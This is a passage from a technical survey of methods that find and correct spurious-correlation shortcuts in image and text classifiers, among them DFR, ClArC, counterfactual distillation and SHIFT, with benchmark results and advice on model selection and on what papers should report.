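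On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. Nine were shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, but neither model used it. On film reviews, the patterns were mostly words that express sentiment, and none of those tested counted as a shortcut. This is the right result because the task is to judge sentiment, and it provides a useful negative control for any discovery method.

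The most successful use of these groups on BERT gave each training example an inverse-probability weight based on its groups. It also combined the main model's predictions during training with those of a simple model given only the patterns, so the main model depended less on learning them. On HANS, a test set in which shared words do not guarantee that one sentence follows from another, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points.

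The ranking changed on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as religions or ethnicities are correlated with toxicity. The score is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, formed from two labels and eight identities, rather than accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed. Standard BERT scored 59.0%, and the combination that won on HANS scored 64.7%. Retraining only the last layer on the automatically found groups reached 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that an earlier study reached with groups labelled by hand.

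Whether the discovered patterns work better than a simple word list also depends on how they are used. The ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and named none of the eight identities, while the system's patterns covered six. With last-layer retraining, the patterns scored seven points higher than the word list. When the pattern-only model contributed to the prediction and no extra weights were used, the word list scored 3.4 points higher. The patterns had made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones.

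This system will miss shortcuts such as topic or writing style, because code that checks for words, lengths and formatting cannot express them. An edit that removes one pattern also removes others that occur with it, which can make each one look more influential than it is. To test discovery fairly, a benchmark needs confounders that its builder has recorded but withheld from the method, including some that no simple rule can detect.

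## Methods that correct a trained model

Ravuru and Srivastava's toxic-comment classifier improved most when they retrained only its last layer. Several other methods also start from a trained model that relies on the confounder. They replace part of the model, edit its internal features or train it further on new examples. In a benchmark, all these methods can start from the same faulty model, so differences in the results come from the correction rather than the original training.

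### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' features for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that standard training often produces good features for the intended task but gives the confounder too much weight in these sums. Their method, **deep feature reweighting** (DFR), trains the whole network in the standard way, then keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces the last layer with one trained on a small set with equally many examples from every group.

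To test the argument, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. They then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images with matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without minority images and did very badly on ordinary test images, yet it recognized birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the other two. All three started from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so they may have had much of this ability before training on Waterbirds.

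Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern without pretraining, using images with two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the confounder. The bottom half determined the label and, depending on the dataset, showed one of two digits that were harder to tell apart, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves matched in every training image, the networks used only the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer trained on balanced data could still classify the digits and clothing in the bottom half, but could not reliably classify the cars and trucks. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the new layer worked for all three datasets.

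DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO scored 91.4% and 88.9%, but it needs group labels for all the training data, while DFR needs them only for the balanced set. In these experiments that set came from the validation data, which most of the other methods used only for tuning, so DFR had extra images to learn from. DFR lowered average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training, by about four points on both datasets. The balanced set should be new to the network, since Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused training images.

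A new last layer can only use the features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers. They train the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues had limited success when they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network to make it rely more on shape. On images where shape and texture conflicted, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%.

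### Removing or penalizing a direction

Suppose that adding a watermark to any image shifts its features in roughly the same direction. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that estimate this direction and make the model less sensitive to it.

Estimating the direction of a confounder, such as a watermark, requires examples with and without it, normally from a single class. If the examples came from both classes, most of those with a watermark would also share a label, and the estimated direction would mix the watermark with the intended feature. A simple estimate is the average feature vector with the watermark minus the average without it. A common alternative is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction, but the direction that best separates the sets may differ from the direction that leads from one to the other.

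Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, checked such estimates of a confounder's direction by adding an artefact to images and measuring how the features moved. For one network on three datasets, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the average movement was above 0.9 for an estimate equivalent to the difference in averages, and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers. Heatmaps based on the different estimates looked alike on these datasets, so a plausible heatmap does not prove that the direction is right. Anyone who adds a confounder artificially can run the same check.

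**Projective ClArC** (P-ClArC) inserts a fixed step between two layers. Write a for an image's feature vector, v for the estimated direction scaled to length 1, and z for the average feature vector of examples without the confounder. The step replaces a with

(I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix. The first term removes the part of a that lies along v, and the second fills in the average value. If v = (0, 1), a = (3, 5) and z = (1, 2), the result is (3, 2). The first number survives, and the second is now the same for every image.

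The projection harms accuracy when the intended feature overlaps with v. Suppose the intended feature lies along the first coordinate and v = (0.6, 0.8). Raising the feature by 1 shifts the vector by (1, 0) before the projection but by (0.64, −0.48) after it, so a later layer that uses the first coordinate loses 36% of the signal. The fraction lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the feature's direction and v, so a cosine of 0.9 removes 81%. The projection also applies to images that never had the confounder, and to classes for which the attribute is legitimate evidence.

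**Right Reason ClArC** (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, leaves the features alone and retrains the later layers with a penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ · (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from a, and m gives each class a weight. The expression in the outer brackets is the rate at which the weighted sum of the scores changes as a moves along v. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts it from the correction. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues recommend randomly setting each weight to +1 or −1 for every image. If both weights in a two-class model were always +1, one score could rise as fast as the other fell, and the penalty would be zero even though the model relied on the confounder.

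In both methods the layers before the correction must stay frozen. Otherwise the network could move the confounder to a different direction.

### Adding counterfactual images

**Counterfactual knowledge distillation** (CFKD) corrects the model by changing the training data. It comes from *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The method has four steps:

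1. For each image, use a generative model to make a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's answer.
2. Ask a teacher, either a human expert or a reliable model, whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the new image to the training data with the original label.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset.

One task in the 2023 paper is to tell primordial ovarian follicles from growing ones. Growing follicles have additional granulosa cells, but they also tend to be larger. If the generator only enlarges a primordial follicle and the classifier's prediction changes to "growing", the teacher keeps the label "primordial". This adds a large primordial follicle, which belongs to a minority group, to the dataset.

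When an edit changes an image's true class, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds the edited image with its new label. A later implementation discards such images because most of them fall into groups that are already large.

The methods differ in what they need besides class labels:

| Method | What it changes | Extra information |
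|---|---|---|
| DFR | The last layer | Group labels for a small balanced set |
| P-ClArC | The features at one layer | Confounder labels for a sample of images |
| RR-ClArC | All layers after a chosen one | Confounder labels for a sample of images |
| CFKD | The training data, then the model | A teacher's verdict on each generated image |

DFR needs examples from every group. The ClArC methods need at least one class that contains both values of the confounder. Only CFKD works when class and confounder are perfectly correlated in the training images.

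### Five corrections on scarce data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared these four methods and group DRO under deliberately difficult conditions. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of that method.

The experiments used five two-class image tasks. In Squares, the brightness of a small square determines the label, and background brightness is the confounder. In CelebA Smiling, the confounder is the opacity of an added watermark, and in CelebA Blond it is gender. Camelyon17 contains tissue images with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts. The fifth task uses the follicle images, with size as the confounder.

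Every task except Follicles has two training sets. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has one value of the confounder and 98% of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values and only the other is 98% confounded. The confounder is a much less useful shortcut in the asymmetric version, where a rule that uses only the confounder gets 74% of the training images right, compared with 98% in the symmetric version.

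Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, which leaves 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. Follicles has 1,507 images with their natural correlation, and 93 training images in its smallest group. The starting model for each dataset was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, and every method corrected that same model. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by the worst-group accuracy, when the methods that need group labels had the true ones:

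| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
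| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
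| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD has the highest average in six of the nine rows and the second highest in two. Its mean over all nine is 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% for the uncorrected models. It has the best worst-group accuracy in only four rows, and on symmetric Smiling the best score is close to guessing. The Follicles scores are imprecise because the test set holds a tenth of the images, with only about 12 in the smallest group. The 66.7% that four methods share may be 8 correct out of 12.

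CFKD's main advantage is that it creates new minority images, which can reduce the geometric skew. The other methods have only the same eight minority images, and giving those more weight does not reduce the skew. CFKD also ran with mostly default settings and needed no group labels, so it avoided two problems that hurt the other methods.

CFKD also had more help than the other methods. Its teacher was a network trained on an unconfounded version of the same dataset. With four generated images for each of 1,000 originals, this network could provide up to 4,000 verdicts, which a practitioner would have to get from an expert. CFKD took the most computing time as well, because it first trains an image generator. The methods could rank differently if the comparison accounted for verdicts, labels and computing time.

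On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated tissue images but could not find the cause of the drop. The images seemed realistic, but it would take a pathologist to judge whether an edit had turned healthy tissue into cancer.

DFR was at a particular disadvantage. Delzer and Bender built its balanced set from training images so that every method had the same data, although Kirichenko and colleagues advise against this. The set had 32 images in most cases, and the uncorrected model usually classified all of them correctly. Because Delzer and Bender also continued training the existing last layer instead of starting a new one, the loss was close to zero from the start and the weights hardly changed. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the uncorrected model classified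 only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained ten points.

Delzer and Bender suggest another reason for DFR's failure on Squares: simple features may be easier to separate in earlier layers. Their CFKD results count against this, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer in this study and reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares. The last layer evidently received enough information, and DFR failed because it lacked suitable data.

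### Inferring the group labels

Since real datasets often lack group labels, Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from **Spectral Relevance Analysis** (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy maps how much each pixel or internal feature contributed to the model's output, then groups images with similar maps. If the model relies on the watermark for some images and the mouth for others, the two sets should form separate clusters.

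Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels here, so the researchers plotted the maps and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. The labels were nearly perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority group, and only 20% of them had the right confounder label. SpRAy found no usable groups for either version of Blond, where the clusters often followed the colour of the background. On symmetric Camelyon17, a black bar in a few images from one hospital stood out more than the colour cast.

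These are the scores with inferred labels, for the datasets where the labels were good enough to try:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
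| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Most averages are lower with inferred labels than with true ones, and RR-ClArC now makes the follicle classifier worse than it was before correction. But some scores rose, including RR-ClArC's by 7.2 points on symmetric Squares, where the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones. Better labels cannot explain that gain, so it must come from elsewhere in the procedure, most likely the choice of settings.

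### Tuning on two images

Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy on the validation set to choose the settings of every method except CFKD. With two images in a minority group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A single image then changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, which is more than many of the differences in the tables above.

If a poor model is right on 30% of a minority group, it has a 9% chance of classifying both of the group's validation images correctly. If someone tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. A good model that is right on 80% of the group has a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two images. A poor model is therefore more likely to be selected by luck when a method has more settings to try.

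This hurt the ClArC methods most, because they required large searches. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both depend on which layer the direction comes from and how it is estimated, and RR-ClArC also needs a penalty strength, which Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to 10 million. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, the validation score was highest at layer 1 and the test score at layer 6. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% at test, but changing only how the direction was estimated would have given 81.1%. With inferred labels on symmetric Smiling, the RR-ClArC search produced a model that did about as well as the best one found with true labels, but the model chosen by validation score reached only 57.0%.

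Group DRO had only one setting to tune and gave steadier results. CFKD used **feedback accuracy**, the share of generated images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This measure uses many judgments instead of two images, but it depends on the teacher being right. When a benchmark has so few minority validation images, its results partly reflect how many settings each method has, so its builder should report how many configurations were tried for each method and repeat the experiment with different validation samples.

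The study used one architecture and one starting model per dataset, and the minority groups were tiny. Its ranking is weak evidence of how the methods compare on large datasets or with pretrained networks, where DFR did well in the original experiments.

### When the labels fit both rules: Bias in Bios

A test based on short biographies has become a standard example of fully confounded training data. The data come from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The task was to predict the person's occupation from the biography without the sentence that states it.

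They also tried deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "his". For each occupation, they measured the difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognized people who held it. Across occupations, this difference correlated with the share of women at 0.82 to 0.86 before the deletions, depending on the type of classifier, and at 0.71 to 0.74 after them. Other words evidently carry information about gender, so a benchmark builder cannot remove this confounder by deleting a list of words.

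In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned the biographies into a fully confounded benchmark. Their training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender predict the label equally well. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On the test set, the classifier identified profession correctly for 61.9% of people, but its predictions matched gender for 87.4%.

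These two figures give the classifier's accuracy on each kind of person. If a is the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and b is the accuracy on those who don't, the profession score is (a + b)/2 and the gender score is (a + 1 − b)/2. Solving for both gives a of about 99% and b of about 25%, so the classifier had learned mostly gender.

### Removing internal features by hand

The correction that Marks and colleagues propose, called **SHIFT**, lets a person decide which internal features the classifier may use. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize. SHIFT then works as follows:

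1. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if the feature were zero. Multiplying the feature's value by the slope of the loss gives a fast approximation, and averaging the slope over several values between zero and the actual one makes it more accurate.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects. A person looks at the texts that activate each one most strongly, and at the words that the language model would predict differently without it.
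3. Set every feature that the person considers irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original training data with those features still at zero.

Step 1 left 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. Some promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. The table gives the results on the balanced test set, where the ideal gender score is 50%.

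| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

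Retraining helps even though gender still predicts every training label, because most of the gender features are set to zero and the classifier has to rely on the remaining features. Its results are close to those of a classifier trained on balanced data.

For the fifth row, the researchers used the balanced set's labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Choosing features by human judgement, without those labels, worked equally well on profession and 13 points better on the worst group. For the sixth row, they removed neurons instead of autoencoder features. This worked much less well even with the labels, and a person could not have chosen the neurons because almost none were interpretable.

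*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a faster way of choosing which features to inspect. Its method, CircuitLasso, predicts the label from the autoencoder features at one layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A person then examines the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender. The computation took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and 107.4 seconds on the larger Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4. These times exclude the manual inspection, which covered 41 to 71 features depending on the model and method and probably took much longer.

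The table gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
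| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |

The SHIFT scores for Pythia-70M are identical to those from 2024, so Yin and colleagues probably copied them. The new evidence is that a selection method that needs fewer resources gives similar results, and that both methods work on larger models if the classifier is retrained. Without retraining, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on Gemma-2-2B was only 43.7%.

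The classifier was choosing one profession far too often, whatever the person's gender, so that low score doesn't show that it still relied on gender. Its gender score of 51.6% implies, by the earlier arithmetic, similar accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (74%) and people who don't (71%). One of the two groups that don't fit the pattern scored 43.7%, so the other must have scored about 99% for them to average 71%. Removing features had probably shifted the balance between the two professions, and retraining could restore it.

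### Where the missing information comes from

The labels in the Bias in Bios training set fit both profession and gender, so a successful method needs other information to determine which one the classifier should predict. SHIFT uses a person's decisions about 67 features. The concept bottleneck uses a list of concepts and restricts the classifier to the similarity between a text and each concept. CFKD uses the teacher's verdicts, and the Redwood feature-strength study used prompts that named the intended feature.

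Marks and colleagues argue that human judgement is the right source. In their view, the problem with gender is that nobody intended the classifier to use it, not that it predicts the labels too poorly, so a remedy should not depend on finding data where gender fails to predict the label. This view fits the looser sense of "confounder" and also applies when there are no minority examples, for instance when each class comes from a different data source.

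However, the person has to be able to recognize the confounder. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect what they leave out. A feature may also mix relevant and irrelevant information, in which case removing it loses some of the relevant information, just as projecting out a direction that overlaps with the intended feature does. For larger models, someone must first train the autoencoders. Their quality affects the result so much that researchers have turned this kind of test into a metric for autoencoders, the spurious correlation removal score.

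Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they built the training set themselves and knew that gender was the confounder when they judged the features. Yin and colleagues looked specifically for features related to gender. In a stricter benchmark, at least two people who know the task but not the confounder would judge each feature. The published results would include how often the judges agreed and how many judgements they made, just as other comparisons report how many group labels a method used.

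## Selecting and scoring models

Most debiasing methods have settings to choose, such as the penalty strength in IRM, and training can stop at different points. Each method therefore yields many candidate models, and the researcher has to pick one before the final test. That choice can matter as much as the method. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the worst-group accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds ranged from 65.7% to 80.1%, depending on whether they stopped early and whether they augmented the data with randomly altered copies of the images.

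Researchers usually keep the model with the highest accuracy on validation data held back from training. If those data share the training data's spurious correlation, this favours models that use the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour is right on 85% of such data, compared with 75% for one that uses only the digit. As the IRM penalty grows and the model moves from colour to digit, its validation accuracy falls by up to ten points. A search over penalty strengths will therefore tend to choose a value near zero, which makes IRM nearly the same as standard training.

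Validation data that resemble the test set bias model selection in the opposite direction. If the link between colour and label is reversed in both sets, the search picks the model that relies least on colour, or even one that overcorrects. The researcher has then used labels from test-like data to decide which feature the model should rely on. Someone who doesn't know how conditions will change can't select a model this way.

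### DomainBed's three selection rules

Choosing settings is itself a learning problem, according to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, because every selection rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. They regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete. Their software, DomainBed, compares methods that train on several environments and face a new one at test time. It offers three rules:

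1. **Training-environment validation.** Hold back a fifth of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
2. **Leave one environment out.** For each choice of settings, train once without each training environment and measure accuracy on the one left out. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the environments. This assumes that the training and test environments come from the same wider collection of environments.
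3. **Test-environment validation, or oracle selection.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark. They include it to see what a method could achieve with better selection, and they evaluate each method on the test environment only 20 times, once for each choice of settings. They also fix the number of training steps, so nobody can use the test environment to choose a stopping point.

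They compared standard training with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test environment they tried 20 random choices of settings, then repeated the whole study twice more with new settings, new starting weights and new data splits. This took 45,900 networks. Under each of the three rules, no method's average accuracy was more than one point above that of standard training. These are the results for standard training and IRM:

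| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, standard | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM matches standard training under one model selection rule and leads by almost 12 points under another, even though both rules choose from the same candidate models. Using oracle selection for IRM and ordinary validation for standard training would give IRM a lead of 18 points.

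The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three turns, with each environment serving once as the test set. In two of these turns, the training data include the environment with reversed colours, so colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images and a model gains little from using it. The remaining turn is the usual test, in which colour is reversed only in the test set. A model that scored 73% in each of the two easier turns and 10% in the hard one would average 52%, so the first row is consistent with complete failure on the reversed test set.

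Leaving one environment out probably does so badly here because there are only two training environments. When one is held out to test IRM's settings, IRM trains on only the other and has no second environment to compare it with.

The general finding covers more than confounders, since Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets with a planted spurious correlation. The others change features such as drawing style, rotation or camera location, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that such changes probably leave the link between image and label intact. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would be 1.8 points behind standard training under oracle selection, so its large gain on the one dataset made for it is hard to see in the overall average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also say that their strong results for standard training don't refute earlier work. They used a larger network, heavy augmentation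 and careful tuning, and other methods might benefit from these too.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a study of models that combine video, sound and other inputs. They trained 7,402 networks with training-environment validation and describe the gains over standard training as marginal. That description fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method led by one point, but not on motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% against 69.9% for standard training. Their stronger finding is that rankings don't carry over from one task to another. The method that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults, behind standard training.

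### Pretrained weights and single test environments

DomainBed starts most of its networks from weights trained on ImageNet's labeled images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that this can leak information about the test environment, since many test environments consist of ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet.

To test whether a benchmark's training data improves pretrained features, one can compare training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves those features unchanged. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, training only the last layer gave 67.9% and training the whole network gave 65.5%, so the benchmark's training data had added nothing useful to the features. On sketches, which look little like ImageNet photographs, training the whole network gave 77.1%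 and training only the last layer gave 45.9%.

With self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels, training the whole network was better on Office-Home too (57.3% against 43.4%). Yu and colleagues therefore recommend either this kind of pretraining or none. When they ranked ten methods again, RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. The rank correlation with results from untrained networks was 0.26 for the old ranking and about 0.6 for the two new ones. With only ten methods, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the improvement is suggestive at best.

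One method, SWAD, came first in every ranking and beat standard training by two to three points. The 2020 comparison did not include it, so the general claim that nothing beats standard training is out of date.

The other criticism is that each model is tested in only one environment. DomainBed allows different settings for each test environment, which makes it easier to fit the settings to the test, even unintentionally. Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy oracle selection gained over ordinary validation. On one part of NICO++, the gain was 1.26 points when a model had to suit one test environment, 0.84 for two and 0.72 for three. In a confounder benchmark, the equivalent of using several test environments is to choose one model per method and run it on all the test sets, including the unconfounded and reversed ones.

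Larger pretrained models make leakage harder to rule out. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that leakage often compromises tests of models such as CLIP, whose hundreds of millions of captioned training images may already include the conditions meant to be new.

### What SpuCo found about existing tests

Joshi and colleagues asked the same questions about benchmarks with planted confounders. Their software package, SpuCo, runs the main debiasing methods in a common framework. They trained models on Waterbirds, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. They also built SpuCoAnimals, a larger dataset of ImageNet photographs with four classes. Landbirds appear mostly on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors, and big dogs outdoors.

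The table gives worst-group accuracies. Ranges cover runs that differ in augmentation or early stopping.

| Method | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.7–80.1% | 10.3–23.5% | 9.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| Group balancing | 87.5–88.1% | 50.6–50.8% | 41.1–49.1% |
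| DFR | 90.6% | 50.8% | 42.6% |

Without pretraining, no method did noticeably better on Waterbirds than random guessing, which gets 50% in every group. The dataset is too small to teach a network what distinguishes the birds, so differences between methods when the network is pretrained may reflect how well each one uses features the network already had. This is reasonable to measure, since practitioners do use pretrained networks, but it can't show that a method helps a network learn the intended feature.

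JTT did well on Waterbirds with a pretrained model, but barely better than standard training on SpuCoAnimals. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the four classes and their backgrounds at different speeds, which made the errors of JTT's first model a poor indicator of which images were in minority groups. The background labels in SpuCoAnimals came from CLIP, so some images may be in the wrong group.

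They also built SpuCoMNIST, a dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds, to study conditions that researchers can't control in Waterbirds. With 0.1% of the labels wrong, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.8% to 56.9%. This small error rate has a large effect because the minority groups are only 0.5% of each class. A mislabelled majority image usually lands in another class's minority group, so about a sixth of the images in those groups may be mislabelled.

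### What a published result should disclose

SpuCo tunes every method with group labels in the validation data, including methods that need no group labels for training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does the same and discloses it, with a table of the stages at which each method uses group labels. Using one rule makes the comparison more even, but the results don't show how a method would perform without any group labels. Yu and colleagues count selection by worst-group accuracy as oracle selection for any method presented as not needing group information.

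*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the methods it compares by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. This sorting still puts JTT and DFR in the same category, although DFR also trains on the labelled validation images. Methods that had to be rerun on a new dataset got the same tuning budget as the paper's own method.

A reader needs at least these five facts to judge a comparison:

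| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Group labels in training | Which attributes, for how many examples, and whether the labels are true or inferred |
| Group labels in validation | The number of images in each group, and their role: choosing settings, stopping, or training part of the model |
| Pretraining | The data, whether it included class labels, and a result from random weights if the dataset is large enough |
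| Tuning budget | The settings and ranges searched, the number of trials for each method, and the selection rule |
| Seeds | The number of runs, and which random choices changed between them |

"Three seeds" can describe different experiments. In DomainBed, each repetition includes a new search for settings, so the error bars include variation from the search. Yu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues search once, then retrain with the best settings on two more seeds. This takes much less computation (12 networks instead of 60 in Yu and colleagues' case), but the spread between runs doesn't reflect the chance that one method's search happened to find better settings.

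### Four scores and what they hide

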